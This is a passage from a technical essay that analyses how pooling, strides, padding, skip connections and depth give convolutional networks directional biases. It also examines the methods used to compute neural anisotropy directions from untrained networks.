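The linear model has no nonlinear step between the convolution and the pooling. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, proved a similar result for a network that has one. This network applies a convolution and then a nonlinear function, averages the results over ω neighbouring positions, and combines the averages linearly. They replaced the network with its neural tangent kernel (NTK), a measure of similarity between two images that describes how the network trains while its weights stay close to their initial values. Kernel ridge regression with this kernel fits a weighted sum of the similarities to the training labels and penalises complicated solutions.

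A kernel method learns some functions from fewer examples than others, and the kernel's eigenvalues give the order. A large eigenvalue means that few examples suffice. Misiakiewicz and Mei showed that average pooling multiplies the eigenvalue of every function of frequency j by

κ_j = 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/ω) cos(2πjk/d), with k running from 1 to ω − 1,

where d is the number of pixels in a one-dimensional image that wraps around at the ends.

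Here, a function's frequency describes how it changes when the image shifts. The simplest function with frequency j is the projection onto a Fourier wave of that frequency. The sum has a closed form, κ_j = ω |m[j]|², where m[j] is the gain at frequency j of averaging over ω pixels. The quantity that controls curvature in the linear model therefore also ranks the frequencies in this nonlinear model. With pooling over pairs of pixels (ω = 2) and d = 128, κ is 1.71 at frequency 16, 0.29 at 48 and 0.02 at 60. Without pooling, κ is 1 at every frequency, so none has an advantage.

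In this theory, the kernel can still represent most frequencies after pooling, but high frequencies become harder to learn. A component becomes impossible to learn only when κ_j is exactly zero, as at frequency 64 in this example.

Misiakiewicz and Mei checked their predictions by simulation, using images of d = 30 pixels, each +1 or −1. One target function added up the products of every three neighbouring pixels, so it did not change when the image shifted. The other added up the same products with alternating signs, which gives it the highest possible frequency. The kernel without pooling had the same test error on both. With pooling over five positions, the kernel did worse on the alternating target (κ = 0.2) than on the shift-invariant one (κ = 5). Pooling over the whole image made the alternating target unlearnable.

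Pooling helped on the shift-invariant target. For patches of q = 10 pixels, the theory predicts that learning this target takes around dq² = 3,000 examples without pooling, and a fifth as many with pooling over five positions. This is the reason to use pooling. If the class of a photograph rarely changes when the picture moves by a pixel, a network benefits from needing fewer examples to learn functions that ignore such shifts.

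The analysis treats averaging and subsampling separately, which the ablation may not have done. Misiakiewicz and Mei conjecture, with numerical support, that subsampling after averaging leaves low frequencies about as easy to learn as before, as long as it keeps at least one value from each averaging window. They proved this only for shift-invariant functions, with a window equal to the subsampling step. In this one-layer setting, the averaging creates the preference for low frequencies. The theory does not cover how features change during training, and it assumes images made of random signs rather than photographs.

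### A convolutional network with no pooling

The ablation suggests that convolution alone favours no frequency over another. A theory of linear convolutional networks supports this but also shows how a directional bias can remain without pooling.

In *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) studied a network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, without nonlinearities or pooling. The kernel is as large as the image and wraps around at the edges. The matrix of such a convolution has the Fourier waves as its eigenvectors, whatever the kernel weights. Training the convolution can therefore change only its eigenvalues, which are the gains for each frequency.

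This constraint appears in the equations for gradient descent. Pinson and colleagues describe a dataset by the patterns that distinguish its average class images, from broad differences to fine ones. In a fully connected linear network, how fast the network learns each pattern depends on the pattern's strength. In the convolutional network, the equations also contain the pattern's Fourier transform. Pinson and colleagues find that this network ends up using only the dominant frequencies of each pattern, and they call this the dominant frequency bias.

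The theory is simplest when all images in a class are identical, as in D(v) with σ = 0, because the pattern is then v itself. If v is a Fourier wave, its transform has two entries of size 1/√2 whatever its frequency, except for the four self-paired waves, which have a single entry of size 1. From small initial weights, the network's response at each frequency grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the size of the transform's entry there, so nearly all waves are learned equally fast. This matches the even accuracies in the ablation.

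A random direction, by contrast, has its length spread over all 1,024 coefficients, the largest of which is typically about 0.08 in size. By the same equations, the response to it would start growing roughly nine times more slowly than the response to a single wave. A convolutional network without pooling could therefore learn one wave as easily as another and still learn waves more easily than mixtures of waves. The ablation tested only Fourier directions, so it could not have detected this difference.

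Pooling would add its own factor to these dynamics. In the linear pooling model, the early growth rate at frequency ℓ is proportional to |m[ℓ]|, because the signal passes through the prefilter on its way to the final layer and the gradient passes through it on the way back. This favours frequency 16 over frequency 60 by a factor of 9.4.

### Max pooling and ReLU

Theorem 1, Lemma 1 and the kernel results concern average pooling. Many networks instead use max pooling, which takes the largest value in each block. Misiakiewicz and Mei leave this case to future work. Max pooling has no gain m[ℓ], because the maximum of a sum of two waves need not equal the sum of their maxima.

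For a pair of values a and b, though, there is a useful identity:

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

Max pooling is average pooling plus an extra term. This term responds to the fine detail that averaging removes, but it discards the sign of the difference between the values being pooled. Classifying D(v) depends on that sign, because one class contains +v and the other −v.

If the noise has the same strength in every direction, as in Lemma 1, the extra term does not help when pooling acts on raw pixels. Changing the label flips the mean of every difference a − b, and the noise is symmetric, so the absolute differences follow the same distribution for both classes. They are also independent of the sums. The best accuracy after max pooling of pairs therefore cannot exceed the best accuracy after average pooling. This argument fails after a convolution and a nonlinearity because the values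 are no longer Gaussian.

The usual nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It can be written as ReLU(u) = (u + |u|)/2, so it outputs half of the original wave plus half of a rectified copy. The rectified copy contains frequencies that were not in the input, including a constant part, so frequencies no longer stay separate in the network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analyse a version of their pooling model with a ReLU and find that the ranking by m² still holds on average if the inputs are symmetric around zero. But their ReLU acts on the frequency coefficients, whereas a real one acts on the value at each position and so mixes frequencies. The kernel result is better evidence that the preference for low frequencies persists with a nonlinearity, because its nonlinear function acts at each position before the pooling.

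For a few frequencies, a network with average or max pooling cannot distinguish a wave from its negative, whatever its weights and nonlinearity. For example, the finest horizontal wave, v, has columns that alternate between + and −, so reversing its sign is the same as shifting it by one pixel. Convolutions and ReLUs do the same thing at every position, so the feature map alternates between two values a and b, and reversing the sign of the image swaps them. Each pooling block contains both values either way, so its average and maximum are the same for v and −v.

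Zero padding breaks the symmetry at the edges of the image, so a network that uses it can give v and −v different scores. The classic LeNet has no padding and pools 2 × 2 blocks twice. Applied to both rounds of pooling, the same reasoning shows that this LeNet must give v and −v the same score at every frequency (k₁, k₂) whose components are both multiples of 8, except (0, 0). There are 15 such points in the accuracy map.

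### Which mechanism acts in trained networks

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe two main ways a layer can create a directional bias, information loss and poor conditioning, but do not say which of them acts in the networks they trained. An anonymous reviewer raised this point in a review published by FlyScholarsCS (2021), arguing that a network that had lost the signal could not reach perfect training accuracy. On this view, information loss could explain LeNet's results, since it was the only network that did not fit its training set, and slow optimisation would explain the others.

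The argument from training accuracy is weaker than it looks, because a large network should reach perfect training accuracy under either mechanism. A pooled image still contains hundreds of noisy coefficients, and the network can memorise the labels from those even if noise hides the signal.

Training on more data gives a better test, as the reviewer also suggested. More data cannot raise the accuracy limit in Theorem 1, but it should help a network that is merely slow to find the signal, because it makes the noise harder to memorise. ResNet-18 did improve, reaching perfect accuracy at σ = 3 even on its least favoured directions, so its layers do not destroy the signal in those directions. Pooling raw pixels in pairs at that noise level would cap accuracy at about 79% even for ℓ = 16.

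Training speed supports the same conclusion. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tracked the training loss of LeNet and ResNet-18 on D(v) for directions from early and late in each network's ranking, at noise levels chosen to bring out the differences. Both networks reached nearly 100% test accuracy in every case, so they could use the signal, but they took much longer to reach a small loss along the late directions.

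LeNet's failures at σ = 0 may well come from lost information. Aliasing cannot explain them, because there is no noise to alias onto the signal. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report failures at "a few distributions". If their LeNet followed the classic design, complete cancellation at the 15 frequencies above would account for these failures.

LeNet's incomplete training at σ = 3 is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the network is small and may lack the capacity to memorise 10,000 noisy images when it hasn't found v.

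For the large networks, the evidence favours slow optimisation as the explanation, but it does not confirm that Lemma 1 explains why optimisation is slow. The lemma describes one average pooling layer in a linear model at random initial weights, and nobody checked its ratio ζ against curvatures measured in ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121. ResNet-18 also does most of its downsampling with strides that have no fixed prefilter, which the pooling model does not cover.

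## Strides, padding, kernel size and depth

All four convolutional networks in the main experiment contain pooling, yet they succeed on very different sets of directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude in their blog post that pooling cannot be the only source of the bias.

One conference reviewer asked Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues about networks that downsample only by striding, and another asked about skip connections, the shortcuts used in ResNet-18. The group replied that strides, padding, skip connections and kernel size had all strongly affected the NADs in preliminary experiments, and that a complete analysis would follow soon.

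That analysis is hard to find. The abstract of *The inductive bias of deep learning* (2023), Ortiz Jimenez's doctoral thesis, covers NADs, the neural tangent kernel, networks that store images or sound, and model editing, but does not mention a study of separate components. Movahedi and colleagues prove some results about components in an appendix and plot what untrained networks of different types look like, but their experiments compare whole architectures, which differ in many ways at once. Pooling is therefore the only component with a published controlled test, but it is unclear what happened to the strides in that test.

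Linear networks with random weights are simple enough that we can work out the effect of each of the other components separately. The results are predictions, and trained networks with nonlinearities may behave differently.

### Stacked convolutions

The expected power of a direction v is the average of (vᵀ∇f)² over random initial weights. If it is large, a small change in the input along v typically changes the score a lot. In the linear pooling model, the expected power at frequency ℓ is proportional to m²[ℓ], so it ranks the frequencies in the same order as the curvature does.

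Take a row of D pixels that wraps around at the ends, and a kernel of K weights w₀, w₁, … drawn independently with mean zero and variance s². The convolution multiplies a wave of frequency k by the gain

ŵ[k] = Σⱼ wⱼ e^(−2πijk/D).

Expanding |ŵ[k]|² gives a sum over pairs of weights. Pairs of different weights average to zero, and each of the K weights paired with itself contributes s² on average. The average of |ŵ[k]|² is therefore Ks² at every frequency.

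A single kernel can still respond very unevenly across frequencies. With two weights, |ŵ[k]|² = w₀² + w₁² + 2w₀w₁ cos(2πk/D), so a kernel whose weights have the same sign responds more strongly to low frequencies, and one whose weights have opposite signs responds more strongly to high frequencies. Both cases are equally likely, so a layer with many kernels contains plenty of each.

When L independent layers are stacked, their gains multiply, so the average power is (Ks²)ᴸ, again the same at every frequency. If a fully connected layer with independent random weights follows, all directions have the same expected power, including those that are not waves. So neither depth nor kernel size creates a preference among directions here.

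ReLUs do not change this. Reversing the signs of all the weights in a kernel swaps which outputs are on and which are off. Both versions of the kernel are equally likely, so each ReLU layer halves the expected power in every direction.

Movahedi and colleagues state a more general theorem, that any fully connected or convolutional ReLU network without pooling or skip connections has equal expected power in all directions. Their written proof starts from a fully connected first layer. For convolutional networks, the result holds when the image wraps around and the stride is 1, but fails with larger strides or ordinary padding.

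### Strides and kernel size

Suppose a network applies a convolution with a stride of 2 to the row, then a fully connected layer to the result. The gradient at a pixel is a sum with one term for each kernel position that covers the pixel, and each term is the product of a kernel weight and a weight from the final layer. Gradients at different pixels are uncorrelated, so a pixel's expected power is proportional to the number of kernel positions that cover it.

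A kernel of three pixels that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel once and the pixels in between twice. For kernels of odd length centred on the even-numbered pixels, and kernels of even length, the counts are:

| Kernel length | Positions covering an even pixel | Positions covering an odd pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
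| 7 | 3 | 4 |

Kernel size matters once there is a stride, because the imbalance disappears when the stride divides the kernel length and otherwise shrinks as the kernel grows.

Strides also compound. After three layers with kernels of three pixels and strides of 2, the expected power repeats every eight pixels in the proportions 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4. In an image, the row and column factors multiply, so the pixels with the most power have 25 times as much as those with the least. (Convolutions with a stride of 1 in between smooth the pattern.)

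In this model, a network that downsamples only by striding has no general preference for low frequencies, but it does favour some pixels over others. An accuracy map over the Fourier basis would hardly show this, because nearly every wave has its squared norm split equally between odd and even pixels. With one strided layer and a kernel of three, these waves all have an expected power of 1.5. The exceptions are the two waves of frequency D/4: the cosine is zero on all odd pixels and has power 1, while the sine is zero on all even pixels and has power 2.

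A better test would train a strided network on D(v) with v confined to the even pixels and then to the odd ones.

### Skip connections

A plain shortcut adds a layer's input to its output. If the layer is a convolution with random weights, the input and output are uncorrelated on average, so their expected powers add. Both powers are the same in every direction, so their sum is too, and in this model a plain shortcut creates no preference for any direction.

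A shortcut past a strided layer has to reduce the resolution too. In the standard ResNet design, a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 2 does this, so the shortcut ignores three pixels out of four. Common initialisation schemes set the variance of a weight in inverse proportion to the number of inputs it is summed with, which makes the one weight of a 1 × 1 kernel much larger than the nine of a 3 × 3 kernel. The expected powers for one such block are:

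| Pixel's row and column | 3 × 3 convolution, stride 2 | With the 1 × 1 shortcut added |
|---|---|---|
| Both even | 1/9 | 10/9 |
| One even, one odd | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Both odd | 4/9 | 4/9 |

With the shortcut, the pixels that had the least power have the most, 2.5 times as much as the next group. This agrees with the research group's preliminary finding that skip connections matter. However, the calculation leaves out the ReLU inside the block, which would reduce the convolution's share further.

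### Padding with zeros

When the image does not wrap around, pixels at the border fall under fewer kernel positions. In a row with zero padding and a kernel of three, the end pixels fall under two positions and the others under three. In a zero-padded image with a 3 × 3 kernel, a corner pixel falls under four positions instead of nine. The difference is larger without padding. In the first layer of the classic LeNet, which uses 5 × 5 kernels, a corner pixel falls under one position and a pixel in the middle under 25.

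Depth strengthens this effect. With a fully connected layer at the end, the expected power of a pixel depends on how many routes lead from it through the layers without leaving the image. After eight zero-padded layers with kernels of size three, a pixel at the end of a long row has about 32% of the power of a pixel in the middle. In an image, a corner pixel has about 10% (0.32²) of the power of a central one.

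So a stack of zero-padded convolutions has a directional bias towards patterns in the middle of the image. The Fourier basis is again poorly suited to detecting this bias, because every wave covers both the border and the middle.

### Global average pooling

ResNet and DenseNet end with global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all its positions and passes one number per map to the final layer. This affects the bias much more than an ordinary pooling layer does.

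In a linear network where every convolution has a stride of 1 and wraps around at the edges, each convolution multiplies every frequency by a gain without mixing frequencies. The global average then keeps only frequency 0, so the output is a constant times the mean of the image, however many layers there are. Such a network can classify D(v) only if v is the even-brightness direction.

Zero padding changes this slightly. Let a single zero-padded convolution with weights a, b and c act on a row. Summing its outputs gives

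(a + b + c) × (sum of all pixels) − a × (last pixel) − c × (first pixel).

The output now depends on three numbers, so the network responds to three independent directions instead of one, but with very different strengths. For a row of 32 pixels and weights of variance 1, the expected power of the summed output is about 93 along a direction close to even brightness, 1 along the difference between the two end pixels, and 0.3 along the remaining direction. Each further layer adds one more pixel at each end, so a network with L layers responds to up to 2L + 1 directions.

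Movahedi and colleagues work through a case with no padding at all. A kernel with weights θ₁ and θ₂ slides over three pixels, and the network averages the two results:

f(x) = ½ (θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃).

The input-gradient covariance, the average of the gradient's outer product with itself, is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 2, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1), with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. Adding (1, −1, 1) to the image leaves the output unchanged whatever the weights, so this network cannot separate two classes that differ only by that alternating pattern.

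The example also shows that one of the theorems in the same appendix is wrong. For a linear convolution followed by global average pooling, the theorem gives a diagonal covariance matrix whose diagonal entries count how often the kernel covers each pixel. The matrix in the example does have these counts, 1, 2 and 1, on its diagonal, but it also has nonzero entries off the diagonal. The network can't detect the alternating pattern because of those entries. Without them, every direction would have some power.

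In the appendix, Movahedi and colleagues find that normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread, gives more weight to patches of the image that vary little across the training data, so the covariance starts to depend on the data and the kernel size. They assume each position has its own scaling factor. Ordinary batch normalisation in a CNN uses one factor per feature map, so it would not reweight the positions against each other.

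### Combs in the frequency plane

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that the NADs of ResNet-18 look like combs of spikes in the Fourier domain. Each NAD contains many separate frequencies. Combining strides with global average pooling could explain this pattern.

The linear network that wraps around can also have strided layers, with a total stride of S. Moving the input by S pixels then moves the last feature map by one position, which does not change its average. The gradient must therefore repeat every S pixels, so it contains only frequencies that are multiples of D/S. Common versions of ResNet-18 for 32 × 32 images have a total stride of 8. This leaves the frequencies 0, 4, 8, … 28 along each axis, or a grid of 64 points in the whole frequency plane.

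Average pooling would not produce the same grid. If averaging over blocks of S pixels does all the downsampling, this prefilter has zero gain at every nonzero multiple of D/S, which again leaves only the mean.

Movahedi and colleagues' plots of untrained networks fit this account. The MLP's covariance matrix resembles the identity. LeNet's has its non-zero entries near the diagonal, as expected if pooling ties neighbouring pixels together. The matrices for ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) are periodic. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and applies the same weights to each, which is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals its kernel size. Neither group attributes the periodic structure to strides, but comparing the spacing of the spikes with the total stride would be an easy way to check.

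Real networks are not confined to such a small set of directions, because ReLUs switch on and off at different places in the image, which makes the gradient uneven. The simplest case is a 1 × 1 convolution with a ReLU and a global average, applied to an image of pure noise. A single pixel passes its ReLU half of the time, and two different pixels both pass a quarter of the time. For a 32 × 32 image, the even-brightness direction has 1,025 times the expected power of each of the other 1,023 directions. All directions have some power, and the other 1,023 together have about half of the total.

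### Repeated pooling

Ordinary pooling layers in a deep network multiply their effects. Averaging pairs of pixels has a squared gain of cos²(πℓ/D) at frequency ℓ. Subsampling then halves the length of the row, so the same wave completes twice as large a fraction of a cycle per pixel, and the next stage has a squared gain of cos²(2πℓ/D). After three stages the total is

cos²(πℓ/D) × cos²(2πℓ/D) × cos²(4πℓ/D).

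Random convolutions between the stages contribute the same average power at every frequency, so they leave the comparison unchanged. With D = 128, and averaging over the sine and cosine of each frequency:

| Frequency ℓ | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 56 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

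One stage of pair-averaging always favours lower frequencies, but a deep network built from such stages can favour a higher frequency over a lower one. Three stages in a row concentrate about nine tenths of the power below frequency 16, yet frequency 24 keeps some power while frequency 16 keeps none.

Pooling may partly explain why DenseNet-121 generalises on so few Fourier directions, since its standard design applies 2 × 2 average pooling after each of the first three blocks. Its NADs also do not run in order from low to high frequency, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out. However, DenseNet-121 also differs from the other networks in its depth, shortcuts and final layer, so isolating the effect of pooling would require an experiment that changes only the number of pooling stages.

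A trained network may still succeed at frequency 16 despite the zero there. A convolution before a pooling stage can't change which frequencies the stage removes, but a ReLU, which the linear model lacks, can move part of the signal to a frequency that survives.

### Depth in trained networks

Random convolutions have no preferred frequencies on average, but depth can still matter once they are trained. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar et al., 2018) analyses a linear network with L − 1 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The convolutions wrap around, and each kernel is as wide as the image. The network computes βᵀx for some vector β, as logistic regression does.

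Many choices of β separate the classes when the data are linearly separable. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads towards a β that satisfies the conditions for a minimum of

‖β̂‖ₚ = (Σₖ |β̂[k]|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 2/L,

subject to yβᵀx ≥ 1 for every training example. Here β̂ is the Fourier transform of β. For a fully connected linear network, the quantity to minimise is the ordinary length of β at any depth, which has no connection with frequency.

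This penalty is small when β uses few frequencies. If a β of length 1 is spread evenly over n frequencies, the penalty is n^((L−1)/2). Quadrupling the number of frequencies doubles the penalty with two layers, multiplies it by 4 with three layers and by 16 with five. A deeper network is therefore more strongly biased towards solutions with few frequencies.

The penalty does not depend on which frequencies the network uses. Suppose the classes differ at two frequencies, with a strength of 1 at frequency a and 0.8 at frequency b, and the coefficients are real. The constraint is β̂[a] + 0.8 β̂[b] ≥ 1. A fully connected network uses both frequencies, with coefficients of about 0.61 and 0.49. A two-layer convolutional network minimises |β̂[a]| + |β̂[b]|, so it uses only frequency a. It would do the same if a were the highest frequency in the image. The choice depends on the data, as in the dominant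 frequency bias that Pinson and colleagues describe.

With three or more layers, a solution that uses only b, with a coefficient of 1.25, is also a local minimum, and the theorem does not exclude it. The network could settle on this weaker frequency because of its initial weights.

With pooling, the choice between a and b would again depend on the architecture. If the two-layer network has a fixed prefilter with gain m[k], without subsampling, the trainable weights must make up for the prefilter to reach a given β̂[k], and the penalty becomes the sum of |β̂[k]|/|m[k]|. If the gain is 0.5 at a and 1 at b, the penalty is 2 for using a alone and 1.25 for using b alone. The network then relies on b, although the classes differ more at a.

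The preference for few frequencies matters in practice even without pooling. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) uses the two-layer result to show that the choice of architecture affects a linear classifier's robustness.

Gunasekar and colleagues assume very wide kernels, and the preference for few frequencies should be weaker with ordinary ones. A kernel of one pixel only rescales the image, so in a two-layer network the penalty is the ordinary length of β and the preference disappears. A kernel of three pixels has a gain that changes slowly with frequency, so it can't amplify one frequency without amplifying its neighbours almost as much. Spanning a row of 32 pixels takes 16 such layers.

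## Computing neural anisotropy directions from untrained networks

Calculations on single layers do not rank directions for a real architecture, which combines many layers with nonlinear steps between them. Training a network on D(v) for every candidate v does not give a full ranking either. The Fourier maps took 514 training runs per architecture and covered only directions chosen beforehand. If an architecture learns certain mixtures of waves more easily, those maps can't show which ones. Testing random directions doesn't identify them either, because random directions all give about the same accuracy.

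Suppose a symmetric matrix C existed such that vᵀCv measured the preference for any direction v. C would have 1,024 × 1,025/2 = 524,800 independent entries, so finding it through training would take at least that many runs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead estimate a matrix of this kind from the slopes of untrained networks.

The neural anisotropy directions (NADs) of an architecture are an ordered set of orthonormal vectors u₁, …, u_D, ranked by the network's preference for separating data along each one. The definition doesn't specify how to measure preference, and test accuracy, training speed and the number of examples needed may give different orders. When a matrix C is used to measure preference by vᵀCv, u₁ is the unit vector v that maximizes this value, u₂ maximizes it among unit vectors perpendicular to u₁, and so on. These vectors are the eigenvectors of C, ordered from largest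 eigenvalue to smallest. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the architecture has no preference and any orthonormal basis will do.

### The two-point problem

The smallest classification problem along v has two examples, an image x with label +1 and the image x + v with label −1. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call this pair a discriminative dipole. They measure a network's confidence in telling the two images apart by

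q(v) = g(|f(x) − f(x + v)|),

where g is any increasing function, such as g(t) = t². For the two-pixel function f(x) = x₁ − x₂, the scores differ by √2 along v = (1, −1)/√2, so q(v) = 2. Along (1, 1)/√2 they don't differ at all, so q(v) = 0. The measure ignores where the boundary lies. Scores of 5 and 3 count the same as scores of +1 and −1, although only the second pair puts the images in different classes.

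For a small step, the slope of the score gives a first-order approximation:

q(v) ≈ g(|vᵀ∇f(x)|).

This problem has no noise for a network to overfit. It is related to D(v) through training speed, which also varied with direction in the Fourier experiments. If training adjusts the weights θ to increase q(v), its speed depends on the length of the gradient ∇_θ q(v).

### A bound on the speed

Let J be the mixed derivative of f, a matrix with one row per weight and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the slope of f with respect to that pixel changes as that weight changes. By the chain rule, the length of ∇_θ q(v) is |g′(|vᵀ∇f|)| × ‖Jv‖. The first factor depends on how strongly the network responds to v, and the second on how sensitive that response is to the weights.

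Lemma 2 of *Neural Anisotropy Directions* bounds the average of this product over random initial weights. If |g′(t)| ≤ αt + β, with α and β not negative, then

E‖∇_θ q(v)‖ ≤ α √(E(vᵀ∇f)²) √(E‖Jv‖²) + β E‖Jv‖.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the factors' root-mean-squares. For g(t) = t², α = 2 and β = 0.

The printed lemma has α² where it should have α, which makes the bound wrong when α is below 1. For example, in logistic regression, f(x) = θᵀx, with normally distributed weights of scale s and g(t) = t²/4, α is 1/2 and the average of ‖∇_θ q‖ is about 0.40s. This exceeds the printed bound of 0.25s but not the corrected bound of 0.5s.

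The expected power of a direction v is E(vᵀ∇f)² = vᵀCv, where C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ] is the input-gradient covariance. The eigenvectors of C therefore rank directions by the first factor in the bound. Similarly, E‖Jv‖² = vᵀE[JᵀJ]v, so the eigenvectors of E[JᵀJ] rank directions by E‖Jv‖².

An upper bound motivates this method but does not prove that it works. If the bound is small for some direction v, training must on average start slowly there, but a large bound allows training to be fast or slow. For example, two directions with bounds of 10 and 1 could have actual speeds of 0.5 and 0.9, so the direction with the larger bound would be slower. The lemma also describes only the very start of training, on a problem with two images.

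A second argument uses the share of random networks that already separate the dipole. For g(t) = t², Markov's inequality shows that the share of networks with q(v) ≥ η is at most vᵀCv/η. With an expected power of 0.01, at most 1% of random networks reach η = 1. This is again only an upper bound, and it can be very loose. If the slope along v follows a normal distribution, the true share in this example is about 10⁻²³. But when the slope distributions differ only in scale from one direction to another, more power always means a larger share, so ranking directions by expected power is still correct.

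### Three architectures with exact answers

For logistic regression, the input gradient is the weight vector θ. Its entries are independent with variance s², so C = s²I, where I is the identity matrix. Every direction therefore has the same power. This is consistent with logistic regression's perfect accuracy at every frequency.

A network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units computes f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼᵀx). Its gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the units that are switched on. The products of different units average to zero because the aⱼ are independent with mean zero. For a single unit, the ReLU halves the average of wwᵀ, by the same sign-reversal argument as for stacked convolutions. The result is

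C = (n/2) s_a² s_w² I,

where s_a and s_w are the scales of the two sets of weights. This architecture has no preferred direction either. (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues state the result without the identity matrix and the number of units, but their proof contains both, with n = D.)

The third case is the linear pooling model, f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x), in which m holds the gains of the pooling prefilter. The gradient at frequency t is m[t]φ[t]θ[t mod M]/√S. Different frequencies have independent entries of φ, so the matrix is diagonal:

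C = (s_φ² s_θ²/S) diag(m²).

Its eigenvectors are the single frequencies, ranked by m². The mixed derivative gives the same order, because E[JᵀJ] = ((s_θ² + s_φ²)/S) diag(m²). (The published formulas leave out a factor of 1/S in both matrices, which does not affect the order in either.)

This model is simple enough to compare the bound with the quantity it bounds. With g(t) = t² and s_φ = s_θ, the average length of ∇_θ q is about 85% of the bound at every frequency, so the bound ranks the frequencies correctly. It is not guaranteed to do so for a deep network.

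### Sampling random networks

For most architectures, nobody can work out C on paper, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate it. Their Algorithm 1 has four steps:

1. Draw random weights from the distribution used to initialise the architecture.
2. For each pixel i, compute (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ))/2h at a fixed image x, where eᵢ is an image with a 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. The D results form one estimated gradient.
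3. Repeat with new weights until there are T estimated gradients.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the gradients vary most.

For example, the three-pixel network with kernel weights θ₁ and θ₂ has gradient (θ₁, θ₁ + θ₂, θ₂)/2, so weights of 1 and 0.5 give (0.5, 0.75, 0.25). The gradient is perpendicular to (1, −1, 1) for any weights, so it never varies along that direction and PCA ranks it last. With many samples, the first component approaches (1, 2, 1), scaled to length one.

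The published scripts *nad_computation.py* and *lenet_nad.py* use 10,000 random LeNets with a single output, h = 100, and an image x of standard Gaussian noise. They keep all 1,024 principal components. PCA first subtracts the average gradient, but this makes little difference because reversing the signs of the final layer's weights reverses the gradient, so the true average is zero. The scripts save singular values in a file named for eigenvalues. Squaring these values and dividing by 9,999 gives the eigenvalues of the covariance, in the same order.

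With only 10,000 samples in 1,024 dimensions, sampling error spreads out the estimated eigenvalues. If the true eigenvalues are all 1, as for logistic regression with suitably scaled weights, the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory predicts that the estimates will range from about 0.46 to 1.74, so a flat spectrum appears to decline almost fourfold. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw a mild decline for their MLP and conjectured that it would vanish with unlimited samples, which this calculation supports. The CNNs' eigenvalues span a much wider range, and sampling error can't account for that.

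### The step of 100

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had to use finite differences with a step of h = 100 to get meaningful results. Derivatives are normally estimated with a small step, and backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, needs no step at all. They suggest that the large step captures the function at a coarser scale and hides local fluctuations, but they leave the question to future research.

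The step of 100 is very large compared with the image x, whose pixels have a standard deviation of 1 and whose norm is about 32. The image x + 100eᵢ is therefore essentially one extremely bright pixel on a faint background, and the finite difference compares it with an image that has an extremely dark pixel in the same place.

In a network built from convolutions, ReLUs and pooling, multiplying the image and all the constant terms by the same positive number multiplies the output by that number too. The finite difference with h = 100 is therefore the same as one with h = 1 in which the background image and the constants are a hundred times smaller. As h grows, the finite difference approaches (f(eᵢ) − f(−eᵢ))/2, where f is computed with the constants set to zero.

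With one hidden layer, this limit removes the effect of the ReLU. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, the estimated gradient becomes half the gradient of the linear network with the same weights. The true gradient at a noisy image depends on which units are on, and in a convolutional network this varies from place to place. In the earlier example of a 1 × 1 convolution with a ReLU and a global average, this variation spread about half of the total power over the 1,023 directions other than even brightness. With h = 100, these directions have about 0.01% of the total.

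A plausible explanation is that the large step removes the irregular part of the gradient caused by ReLUs switching at different places, which would otherwise obscure the pattern set by the architecture. In deeper networks, the ReLUs don't cancel exactly, but the response to a single pixel on a blank background still depends only on the pixel's position relative to the strides and the border.

A finding by Movahedi and colleagues fits this explanation. They obtained much better estimates of C by using GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and faint input images whose pixels had a standard deviation between 0.001 and 0.00001. GELU has a nearly constant slope over such a small range of inputs, so every unit in a feature map responds in almost the same way wherever it is, and the switching disappears here too. Movahedi and colleagues instead attribute the trouble with ReLU to numerical problems.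 One could test the switching explanation by removing the ReLUs from the random networks, computing the gradients by backpropagation, and checking whether the same NADs appear.

For a ReLU network, Algorithm 1 computes its directions from a matrix of responses to very large changes, while Lemma 2 concerns infinitesimal ones. The directions are therefore not the eigenvectors of the matrix in Lemma 2.

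### The mixed derivative

Algorithm 2 uses the other factor in the bound. J has one entry for each pair of a weight and a pixel, which comes to about 11 billion for ResNet-18 on 32 × 32 images and can exceed a trillion. A matrix of that size doesn't fit in memory, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use power iteration. It starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by J, then by Jᵀ, and rescales it, until the vector settles on the direction that J amplifies most. Finite differences and backpropagation can compute these products without storing J.

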